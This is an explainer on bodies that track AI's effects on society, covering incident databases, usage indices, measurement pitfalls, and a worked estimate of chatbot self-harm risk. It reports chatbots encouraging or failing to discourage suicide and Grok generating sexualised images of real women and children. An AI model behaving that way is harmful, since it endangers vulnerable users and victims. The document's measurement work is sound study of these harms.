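# What Standing Observatories of AI's Effects on Society Can and Cannot Measure

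## Who watches AI's effects on society, and what they count

An observatory of AI's effects on society is a body that measures some effect of AI repeatedly, by a stated method, and publishes the results. These effects range from injuries and wrongful arrests to hiring, office work and the news people read. Most AI-specific observatories have started since 2019, several of them in 2025 or 2026. They include an intergovernmental organisation, charities, government units and some AI companies.

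An observatory differs from a single study because it keeps measuring the same quantities, so later readers can compare them before and after some change. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published research on how people use the chatbot. In February 2026 it started Signals, which turns that research "into an ongoing public measurement system" with quarterly updates (OpenAI, 2026).

That comparison only works if the method stays the same, which is why the method has to be public. In practice, methods change. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, changed the way it sorts news stories about AI in November 2024. The US Census Bureau widened its survey question about AI in November 2025. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reworked its data collection for its June 2026 report because people had shifted from chatting with Claude to handing it long tasks. A jump in any of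 these series around those dates may come from the new method rather than from a change in what is being measured.

Observatories also differ from tests of what a model can do. A benchmark measures how well a system solves a fixed set of problems, while an observatory tracks what people and organisations do with such systems and what happens next. A model can perform well for a long time before it has much effect, since one that drafts good contracts changes nothing at a law firm that has not bought it. Benchmark scores therefore can't show how widely AI is used. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of American businesses using AI hovered between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

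### The bodies, by raw material

The raw material sets most of the limits on each number, so it is the most useful way to sort the bodies.

Three well-known trackers work mainly from public reports of things going wrong. The oldest, the AIAAIC Repository, collects incidents and controversies. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, announced the AI Incident Database on 18 November 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, but editors decide what goes in, so the database relies heavily on a few people. It credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor entered its first phase in 2023,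 according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, and uses language models to pick incidents out of a worldwide news feed. All three trackers depend on someone noticing a harm and making it public. The OECD called media-reported incidents "only the tip of the iceberg" when it released the monitor's first version.

A second source is AI companies' records of what their customers ask for. Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Index on 10 February 2025 with about a million conversations, which software matched to a US government list of work tasks. In that edition, about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI's Signals does something similar for ChatGPT, but its first release covers only consumer accounts, so it probably misses much of how companies use it. Outsiders cannot gather such data. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, Goodger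 and Wierzbicka (2026) object that the firms holding the data gain when everyone assumes AI in the workplace is inevitable. They want the law to give researchers access to the underlying records.

Statistical agencies and payroll firms supply a third kind. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to US firms every two weeks, has asked about AI since September 2023, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). It measures use of AI, not its effects. Payroll processors hold more timely and detailed employment data, and the American firm ADP has published a national employment report from its clients' records since 2006. Britain has gone further and created a dedicated unit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), published on 8 June, describes a joint unit of the Treasury and the science and technology department that will build data on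 AI adoption and study its effects on productivity, jobs and incomes. By November ministers had promised it another £23 million, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026). Whether it becomes an observatory in the sense used here depends on what it publishes and how often. Goodger and Wierzbicka want an EU counterpart with live dashboards, because they think infrequent reports will come too late.

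Observatories of news and online content survey audiences and sample what circulates. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, has surveyed online news users for its *Digital News Report* since 2012. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, dates from 2020. Both are older than the boom in generative AI and took up the subject as it arrived, so they have the advantage of some record of what people read and trusted before chatbots existed.

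### Four terms for judging a number

Hardly any of these bodies can directly measure what their readers want to know. They rely on *proxies*, quantities measured in place of the ones that matter because they are easier to obtain, much as a parent takes a child's temperature to check for an infection. Proxies do no harm as long as people remember what they are, but Goodger and Wierzbicka, reporting on a workshop held in Brussels in June 2026, complain that analysts often forget. Analysts take a job's task exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do, and treat it as the risk that the worker will lose the job. If AI can do half of what a translator does, the task-exposure figure is the same whether the agency dismisses the translator, cuts the fee per page, or sends twice as many pages.

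*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A school could count library loans accurately and still not measure "love of reading", because pupils may borrow books they never open. Anthropic's first Economic Index classified 43% of use as "automation", where Claude does the task directly, and 57% as "augmentation", where it works alongside the person. But Anthropic noted that someone may ask for a complete memo, which looks like automation, and then spend an hour rewriting it, which the company's records do not show. So the 43% is decent evidence of how people phrase their requests, but much weaker evidence of how much human work Claude has replaced.

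*Coverage* is the part of the relevant population that a measurement reaches. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage and found that roughly 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment. Surveying more Claude users would not correct this. Weighting the answers to match the workforce would help, but not if the few cooks and drivers who use Claude differ from other cooks and drivers.

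Indicators also differ in timing. A *leading indicator* moves before the outcome of concern, and a *lagging indicator* moves with it or after it. The Brussels workshop put four signals at the top of its list: vacancies for junior staff, task exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in how firms organise themselves, and labour's share of GDP. If the worry is job losses, junior vacancies could plausibly be a leading indicator, since a firm can stop recruiting beginners well before it dismisses anyone. Labour's share of GDP looks more like a lagging indicator, because it falls only once pay or employment has already weakened relative to output.

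Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, suggest that their own company might be a leading indicator for the whole economy. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours there as employees did, and junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Other firms may follow, but an AI developer that builds the tools it uses is an unusual case from which to predict changes at a hospital or a building firm. Only later data from hospitals and building firms can show whether they change in the same way. Economists treat building permits as a leading indicator because they have seen construction follow permits many times. Nobody has such a record for the two changes described next.

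### Two slow changes

*Gradual disempowerment* is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why these systems serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, because a state funded by income tax needs citizens with incomes and a firm needs staff. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence fades, and deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike by workers whom nobody needs has no force. The loss can spread from the economy to politics and culture, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion. None of this requires an AI system to rebel. The economy might seem to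 be doing very well throughout. Labour has taken around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and in the paper's scenario that share drifts towards zero while GDP grows fast. The paper argues from incentives and describes a mechanism rather than measuring it, though researchers have begun to propose measurements. The step most open to doubt is that people will be ignored once their work is no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work and still carry a lot of political weight, though they live in states that depend on the work of everyone else.

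The second worry is *erosion of the information ecosystem*, meaning the producers, channels, checks and habits through which people learn what is true about the world. It could happen in several independent ways. Generative AI makes convincing text, images and video very cheap to produce, so false or worthless material can crowd out the rest. Chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions using journalists' work without sending readers to the publisher, which then loses the advertising and subscription revenue that paid the journalists. People who have fallen for a few fakes may stop believing genuine footage. The ecosystem could erode without a spectacular hoax if checking became a little more expensive each year while fewer people were paid to do it. The two worries also reinforce each other, since citizens who cannot find out what is happening to their institutions are badly placed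 to object.

### Why an accident is easier to record

The AI Incident Database gives three examples of what it collects: an autonomous car kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm causes a "flash crash", and a facial recognition system leads to the arrest of an innocent person. Each has a date, a victim and a machine. The database's founders modeled it partly on aviation, and Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* credits decades of learning from incidents with an eightyfold fall in aviation deaths since 1970. Aviation suits this treatment unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as a crash and investigators can examine the wreck.

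The OECD's definitions are broad enough to include slower harms. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. When the OECD introduced the monitor, it named rising unemployment in some sectors among the harms it had in mind. But the monitor is much narrower than the definitions, because it collects articles about an event for four days, and later coverage will probably show up as a separate event. This suits a car crash but not a ten-year decline in junior hiring, which doesn't happen as a single event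 that the monitor could collect articles about.

Slow changes are also hard to attribute to AI. Investigators can compare an accident with an ordinary day, but nobody can observe the same decade without AI. Junior vacancies also fall when interest rates rise, and local newspapers were closing long before ChatGPT was released. People also have little reason to report slow harms. A wrongly arrested man has a lawyer and a specific event to describe, but when a million people each get slightly worse information than they did last year, most of them don't know it.

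A measure also has to continue for longer than the change it tracks. Records of the labour share of GDP go back more than a century, but many things besides AI affect it. The Economic Index is specific to AI, but it is less than two years old and its method has already had to change. News-based trackers also depend on newsrooms. If AI takes revenue away from journalism, fewer reporters will be looking for AI's harms, and the count of incidents could fall while the harms increase.

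## Incidents: what news-based trackers record and miss

Wei and Heim noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that there was no generally accepted definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database define the term differently. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident and classifies an event that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. If a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, the database counts the event as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it is at most a hazard.

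The database is stricter in other ways. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify. Editors also require a specific event that happened to someone in some setting, whereas the OECD's definition also covers a "circumstance or series of events".

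Both definitions are hard to apply to what happened after xAI, Elon Musk's company, updated its chatbot Grok in late December 2025. The update let users make sexualised images of real women and children. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, users would make about 160,000 images in a day, more than a hundred times the number of incidents the AI Incident Database had recorded by spring 2026.

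Under the OECD's definition, the whole episode can count as one incident, because a series of events qualifies. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate record for every image or post in a campaign, though a victim whose case has its own documentation can get her own record. These rules are sensible for a catalogue, since nobody could use one with 160,000 nearly identical entries. But they mean that the number of entries can't measure the amount of harm, even if every harm reached the trackers. In early December 2026, the newest entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included one for AI-enabled fraud in Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, and one for a South Korean pupil who had cheated in exams with AI and a hidden camera.

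### How the OECD monitor makes an entry

The OECD's process is almost entirely automatic. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same story into clusters, which it calls events. The monitor takes the clusters tagged with AI-related concepts, such as "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", which leaves about 1,000 clusters a day.

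Language models then sort these clusters in two stages, according to the OECD. A small model, GPT-4o mini, processes a summary of each cluster and filters out those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. Because the larger model receives only the remaining clusters, it can't recover an incident that the smaller one filtered out by mistake.

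The same models next classify each article from its contents, and the cluster takes the most common label. If a cluster was first labelled an incident but the models label two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article describes an incident or a hazard, the cluster is dropped. This vote protects against a misleading summary, but it also makes the label depend on how journalists frame the event, so an event with a real victim could be labelled a hazard if most outlets wrote about what might happen next.

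A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and the metadata, which include the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles by highly ranked outlets and does so only once, when the entry is created. If an injured person dies a month later, the incident could therefore still be listed as an injury.

Finally, software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and finds the ten most similar. The model o3-mini checks whether any of them belongs with the new one, and if none does, the monitor gains a new entry. The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, so later coverage tends to get its own entry. A death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement could become three entries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that news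 about an incident often appears months or even years afterwards, as first reports give way to analysis and trend stories.

The merging step can also fail within a single day. On 4 December 2026, the OECD monitor added two entries about the same fall in Bitcoin's price, caused partly by investors' fears of AI-assisted codebreaking.

Of the 17 newest entries on 5 December, the monitor had labelled 11 as hazards and six as incidents. The hazards included a conference speech by the head of MI6, a warning about human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn, Bill Gates's appeal to the US Congress and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. A loose reading of "could plausibly lead to" an incident covers all of these, but it is odd to count a speech about a danger as a hazard in itself.

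Three of the six incidents described general patterns (phishing in Hungary, insider trading in China and the fraud in Brazil). A fourth was a romance scam against an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, which bank staff and police stopped before he lost any money, so it should count as a hazard under the OECD's own definition. The other two involved the cheating pupil and a fabric seller in Vietnam who had used ChatGPT to copy a designer's work. Seventeen entries are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the total is not a count of separate accidents. The OECD's subtitle for the site, "Automated media discourse monitor", describes it more accurately.

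The OECD says in one place that its monitor adds around 10 incidents or hazards a day, and in another that it detects 30. The running totals fit the higher figure better. According to the OECD, the monitor held about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November 2026, and about 19,660 on 5 December. That is an increase of 725 in 25 days, or 29 a day. Some of these entries may be old events that the OECD has reprocessed, so the rate for new events could be a little lower.

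### The change of method in November 2024

The reprocessing is necessary because the monitor used to work differently. Until November 2024 it followed a looser definition, given in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, that covered unexpected events resulting in harm, potential harm or merely "deviations from expected performance". The software searched individual sentences for pairs of names, such as "Tesla" and "Autopilot", and a trained classifier judged whether each sentence described an AI incident involving that pair.

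The OECD reported a precision of 89% for this classifier, meaning that 89% of the sentences it flagged were real incidents, and a recall of 90%, meaning that it found 90% of the real ones. But this doesn't mean that 89% of the old entries were right, because precision depends on how common real incidents are. The test set had 245 real incidents and only 94 other examples, of which the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 27. In the daily news, real incidents are the minority. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 AI-related events are real incidents or hazards, in line with the monitor's recent output. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags just 5% of the rest will produce 27 correct entries and about 48 false ones. The old classifier may have done better on ordinary news than on the test, because the OECD deliberately chose difficult examples for the test.

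The software was even less reliable at recording the details of each entry. It got the type of harm right 57% of the time, and its precision and recall in identifying the harmed group were 69% and 66%.

In November 2024 the OECD changed the definition, the unit of text and the classifier together. It is now applying the new method to older events, which should eventually make the whole series comparable. Until it finishes, a chart that crosses November 2024 may mix two measurements. The revision also changes past figures, so a researcher who downloaded the 2023 figures in the summer of 2024 may get different ones today. Because the new method relies on particular commercial models, the OECD will face the same problem again whenever it replaces them.

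Using shares instead of totals partly corrects for changes in how incidents are counted. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares would stay the same if a new method doubled every count, but would shift if the method were better at detecting some kinds of incident than others, for example deepfakes than car crashes.

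### Volunteers and editors

People do most of this work at the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search in other languages.

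An editor then checks whether the database already has the event, the step that differs most from the OECD's procedure. Atherton and McGregor separate the *report*, a source document, from the *incident*, the database's own summary of what happened. A lawsuit or a regulator's finding normally becomes another report on the existing incident, however late it arrives. When the information scientist Ledford downloaded the database for *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025), it held 3,545 reports on 721 incidents, about five per incident.

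This care keeps the database much smaller. In spring 2026 it had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor had 14,530 entries (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards). The tenfold gap is partly due to the monitor's broader coverage, since a machine can follow more of the world's news than any group of volunteers can. Much of the rest comes from hazards, duplicates and general stories that human editors would have merged or rejected.

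Because the database relies on people to collect reports, its count rises and falls with the work they put in. It took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents. Booth cites the database for a 50% annual rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. Some of that rise may only reflect data collection recovering after 2022.

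The editors' rules have also grown. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes years of revising the guidelines as technologies and harms changed, and a much longer version of the guidelines came out on 1 October 2026. These changes are more gradual than the OECD's switch, so they are harder to spot in a chart.

### Seventy-seven matches, three cases

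Mengesha and colleagues tried to use both trackers to find out how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users came to them for support. They compared 2024 with 2025.

Researchers filtered the OECD's monitor for American incidents that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, injury or psychological harm. They found eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most concerned actual cases of self-harm and the lawsuits that followed, or were composite stories about chatbots' tendency to respond badly to suicidal users. Removing the composite stories and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, and those three involved four instances of harm.

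The raw count rose nearly tenfold, but the cleaned count rose from one to three. So the duplicates distort the trend as well as the level. This is to be expected when a subject becomes news, because journalists retell the earlier cases with each new lawsuit.

The AI Incident Database returned two matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests that drew bad answers from chatbots, and three were composites. The database had twice as many individual cases for 2025 as the OECD's tracker, which has ten times the entries. The researchers' filters may explain part of this, since they relied on the OECD's machine-written labels and would have missed any mislabelled case.

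The database is also a poor measure of the quantity of harm, because a total for the 12 records combines deaths, chatbot users and laboratory test results. The researchers estimated that these records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those came from two composite records, one of which relied on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers' separate estimate, based on usage data, was millions of conversations a year.

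### Six filters between a harm and the record

Why do so few of these harms show up? Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters:

1. *Detection.* The harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. *Attribution.* Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. *Recording.* Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. *Disclosure and reporting.* The record reaches a person who reports it.
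5. *Capture.* The database picks up the report.
6. *Scope.* The report fits the database's definition.

A teenager's death after months of conversations with a chatbot reaches a news-based tracker only if the family finds the conversations, connects them with the death, keeps a copy and talks to a lawyer or a reporter. If the teenager instead becomes more isolated, the family may never look for the conversations.

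The reporting rate, the share of actual harms that reach the record, is the product of the pass rates at the six filters. In a hypothetical case, a kind of harm that passes each filter 90% of the time has a reporting rate of 53%. If it passes each one half the time, the rate is below 2%. A moderate disadvantage at every filter can therefore make one harm look more than thirty times rarer than another that is equally common.

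The harms that news-based trackers record tend to be sudden, dramatic and obviously linked to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to make themselves heard. A fatal driverless car crash has a good chance of being recorded, particularly if a regulator investigates it. Harms from biased algorithms are less likely to be recorded, and often depend on someone going to court. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the least likely to be recorded are cases such as a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

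Even recorded incidents can lack important facts. According to Booth, the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database. When a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, reports name Facebook's owner, Meta, but seldom the tool used to make the video. The mix of subjects in the database also depends on what the news covers. Deepfake scams remain prominent in reporting and therefore in the database's new entries, according to its roundup for February to April (AI Incident Database, 2026).

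The last filter matters most for slow changes, which the database excludes deliberately. Two years after it opened, its review queue had a backlog of risks that did not qualify as incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, traced this to a definition that was too "eventy", and the database now files such material separately as "issues". Under the current guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular cases is an issue. Atherton and McGregor have a label for harm to "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know and check things, but it applies only to a bounded audience, institution or process. A fake video that misleads voters in one election can qualify, but a gradual decline in people's trust in video can't unless someone connects it to a specific event.

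### Workers and children

Ledford tested the OECD's monitor by looking for harm to American workers, which is often slow. The monitor listed workers as affected in 600 American incidents between January 2023 and August 2024, based on 6,744 news reports. It marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all incidents in the monitor. In arts, entertainment and recreation, the share was 70%. The Hollywood strikes had drawn enormous coverage, much of it about what AI might do to actors and writers, and Ledford warns that such coverage can make an industry look more affected than it is.

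The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched it with terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "unemployment", then read the results. Of roughly 126 incidents that matched, 57 concerned AI's effects on labour. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant and all about software that assigns shifts. A search for "unemployment" returned eight, four of them relevant.

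The totals of 600 and 57 aren't comparable, because Ledford left out speculative harms when reading the database and the OECD's figure includes many of them. The OECD data also predate the change of method. At that time, the software that identified the harmed group was right only about two-thirds of the time, and its label for workers included staff at AI companies who were under pressure to build the systems. Ledford concluded that the trackers don't describe labour risks with enough detail and reliability to support policies that protect workers. The study makes a strong case that the trackers' categories are poor for this purpose, but it can't show how many harms to workers the trackers miss, because that would need an independent count.

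In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They gave each incident one code for harm to the individual and one for harm to society. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79.

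The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking of what hurts children most. Dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems build up in private and rarely produce an event that anyone could report, so these harms are "likely under-counted". The researchers infer this from how reporting works, and the study has no outside measurement of dependency to compare with the 79 cases. Their argument is still convincing, since a school finds out about fake nude pictures within days because pupils pass them around, while a child who talks to a chatbot for four hours every evening may not worry anyone.

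The study also recorded no cases of several harms, including erosion of trust in public information, "societal destabilization" and desensitisation. Some of these zeros come from the coding. Each incident could have only one code for harm to society, so an incident filed under toxic content couldn't also count as damage to trust. "Anxiety / distress" has no cases, while the very similar "emotional distress" has 36. Still, the coders didn't pick erosion of trust as the main harm to society in any of the 1,331 incidents, even though it is one of the two slow changes that an observatory would most need to detect.

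Pooling the trackers doesn't solve the problem. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from the same three sources to study how organisations respond to incidents. They did not remove duplicates across trackers, so the number of distinct incidents is smaller by an unknown amount. They also note that the data include lawsuits and public statements but mostly leave out engineering fixes made inside companies.

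Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. If one hospital register contains half of the patients on another, it probably contains about half of all patients. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a patient more likely to be on the other. AI incident trackers badly violate that condition because they all draw largely on the news. Their overlap would mostly reflect shared news coverage, so comparing them would greatly underestimate the number of missed incidents.

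### When a partial record is a lower bound

Defenders of the trackers usually argue that an incomplete record still gives a minimum count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so under-reported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

A tracker's count can be read as a minimum if the entries are distinct events, harm occurred and AI contributed to it. The three self-harm cases left after cleaning meet the first condition, so they support the statement that the OECD's monitor contains at least three such cases for 2025. The raw count of 77 doesn't support "at least 77", because most of the entries repeat a case or don't describe one. The true number may well be higher than 77, but these entries can't show it. Meeting the second condition also requires removing hazards, which would have cut the OECD's total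 by 37% in spring 2026. The condition about AI's role is the hardest to check, since the AI Incident Database records allegations without determining whether they are true.

Double counting matters most where reporting is good. If journalists cover nearly every fatal driverless car crash and the monitor records some of them three times, its count can easily exceed the real number. Biased credit scoring is hardly ever reported, so its count would still be far too low even with a few duplicates.

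A minimum also can't show whether incidents are rising or falling. "At least one in 2024" and "at least three in 2025" would both be true if the real number fell from 900 to 600. A minimum far below any plausible estimate barely narrows the range of possible totals. Mengesha and colleagues accept that at current levels of reporting, the lower bound usually has little effect on their conclusions. Better sources would raise it. The OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, but the law requires companies to report only a narrow range of incidents.

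The other part of the defence, that the records are rich in detail, holds up better, at least for the AI Incident Database. Paeth and colleagues say its purpose is to make similar incidents less likely. A few well-documented cases can be more useful for that than an accurate total. For example, several of the reported suicides followed conversations of thousands of messages. An engineer who reads those cases learns to test whether a chatbot's safeguards still work after weeks of conversation with the same person.

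## Exposure: why a rising count is not a rising risk

Even a tracker that recorded every AI harm exactly once couldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because people use AI far more than they used to. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected. If the chatbot and its users had not otherwise changed, six times as many people would have produced about six times as many harms.

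Three quantities multiply to give the number on a tracker's chart:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is how much opportunity there is for a harm to occur, such as the number of relevant conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is harm per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of harms that are recorded.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations of a risky kind in one year, 20 in every million end in harm, and a tracker records a tenth of the harms. That makes 200 harms, 20 of them recorded. The next year, exposure triples to 30 million conversations, the harm rate halves to 10 per million, and the share of harms recorded doubles to a fifth. Now there are 300 harms, 60 of them recorded. The recorded count has tripled (3 × ½ × 2 = 3) and total harm has risen by half, even though the risk per conversation has halved.

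A crisis helpline deciding how many staff to hire needs to know about the 300 harms, while a parent deciding whether a child may use the chatbot needs to know the harm rate. The tracker can publish only the 60, which is not much use to either of them.

The reporting rate can change even if AI and its users don't. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but some of them had happened earlier, and part of the work went into finding missed cases, especially in media outside the English-speaking world (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Such searches raise the count. Duplicate entries also raise it, and an analyst who can't remove them has to treat them as extra reporting.

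### The OECD's rising count

In a paper published on 10 February 2026, the OECD reported that the number of incidents and hazards its monitor finds in the news rose about 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, from 92 to 324 a month.

A 3.5-fold rise in the count is compatible with almost any trend in the harm rate. Assuming the reporting rate stayed the same, the harm rate fell by about two-thirds if exposure grew tenfold, but rose by three-quarters if exposure only doubled. The period also includes the November 2024 change of method, so part of the rise may come from that change rather than from AI or journalism.

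The OECD notes above the chart on the monitor's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". If the count rose 3.5-fold while the share fell slightly, the number of AI stories must have grown a little more than 3.5-fold.

This share is a better guide than the raw count, since it doesn't rise just because newspapers print more about AI. But its denominator, according to the OECD's methodology, counts news events that mention AI concepts, not uses of AI. The share would follow the harm rate only if AI news grew in proportion to exposure multiplied by the reporting rate. A stock-market boom that produced more news about AI companies would lower the share without making anyone safer. So the falling share is a good reason to doubt that the rise from 92 to 324 shows growing danger, but it is very weak evidence that AI is getting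 safer.

Some hazards are only announcements that someone has started using AI. In late June 2026, OECD's *AIM* listed a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools notice people who may be drowning, and an app by Mexican students that identifies areas at risk of forest fires. Both were labelled hazards, although neither had hurt anyone and both exist to prevent harm. As more pools and fire services adopt AI, entries like these will become more common, so a count of harms that includes them will partly measure how much AI is used.

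The 14 themes in the February paper include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD finds that, by share of coverage, some themes are increasing, some come and go, and some are declining. Because the shares add up to 100%, one theme's share can rise only if another's falls. A theme that fell from 20% of the reports in 2022 to 10% in 2025 would be "declining", even though reports on it would have risen from about 18 a month to about 32.

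These patterns are useful for finding out what worries journalists and their readers. A theme that appears suddenly is also decent evidence of a new kind of harm, but its fading is much weaker evidence of improvement, because editors lose interest in stories that are no longer new.

### Asking a question that has a denominator

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. They rarely know about every case of a disease, and they account for population when they compare the number of cases in two cities. Mengesha and colleagues adapt epidemiological methods to AI incidents.

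An analyst begins by writing a monitoring question in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The *subject* is who or what is at risk, the *opportunity* is what exposes them to the harm, and the *risk event* is the harm to count in each *timeframe*. The subject and opportunity together define the exposure.

Specifying a denominator requires the analyst to make choices that a chart of incidents doesn't show. The question "Are chatbots driving people to suicide?" could be about users, conversations or deaths, and about adults or teenagers. Each version has a different denominator, so the risk may rise in one and fall in another.

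Next the analyst estimates harm and exposure in two periods and grades the evidence. In the top tier, one authoritative source gives the number directly, as official crash filings do. Below that, the analyst combines several partial sources, for example by multiplying a census figure by a survey result. If no public figures support even a rough estimate, experts suggest a plausible range. In the bottom tier, *principled abstention*, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts can't agree or because the top of their range is more than a hundred times the bottom. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result.

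Abstention is the most valuable part of the scheme. An incident database always produces a number, even if it's zero, and readers easily mistake a lack of reports for a lack of harm. From an "unclassifiable" result, a government can at least learn which data it would have to collect.

If the evidence is good enough, the two trends place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
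|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The names describe only the direction of change. Total harm can grow quickly in a "mitigating" case if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls, and a "receding" harm can still be very large.

The grid also doesn't distinguish mild harms from terrible ones unless the analyst includes severity in the question. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the worst AI incidents are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. They write about insurance, where a few enormous claims can matter more than the average. They too want a denominator, and they plot the ratio of incidents to usage for the most advanced AI systems, but a fall in that ratio wouldn't reassure an insurer much if each incident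 cost a hundred times more.

### The self-harm case, step by step

The main worked example is the self-harm question for which the incident databases yielded only a handful of distinct cases. The opportunity is a conversation in which an American user seeks support from a chatbot, and the risk event is one that goes badly. Mengesha and colleagues had to combine other sources to estimate the number of each.

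The estimate of weekly chatbot users in the US combines ChatGPT's worldwide total, the American share of its users (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI sites. It rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every chatbot and every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

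For the harm, they needed the share of these conversations that went badly. OpenAI had published test results for several models, and from these the researchers estimated that replies were "undesired" about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's share and adding up the months gives the totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
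|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Undesired conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

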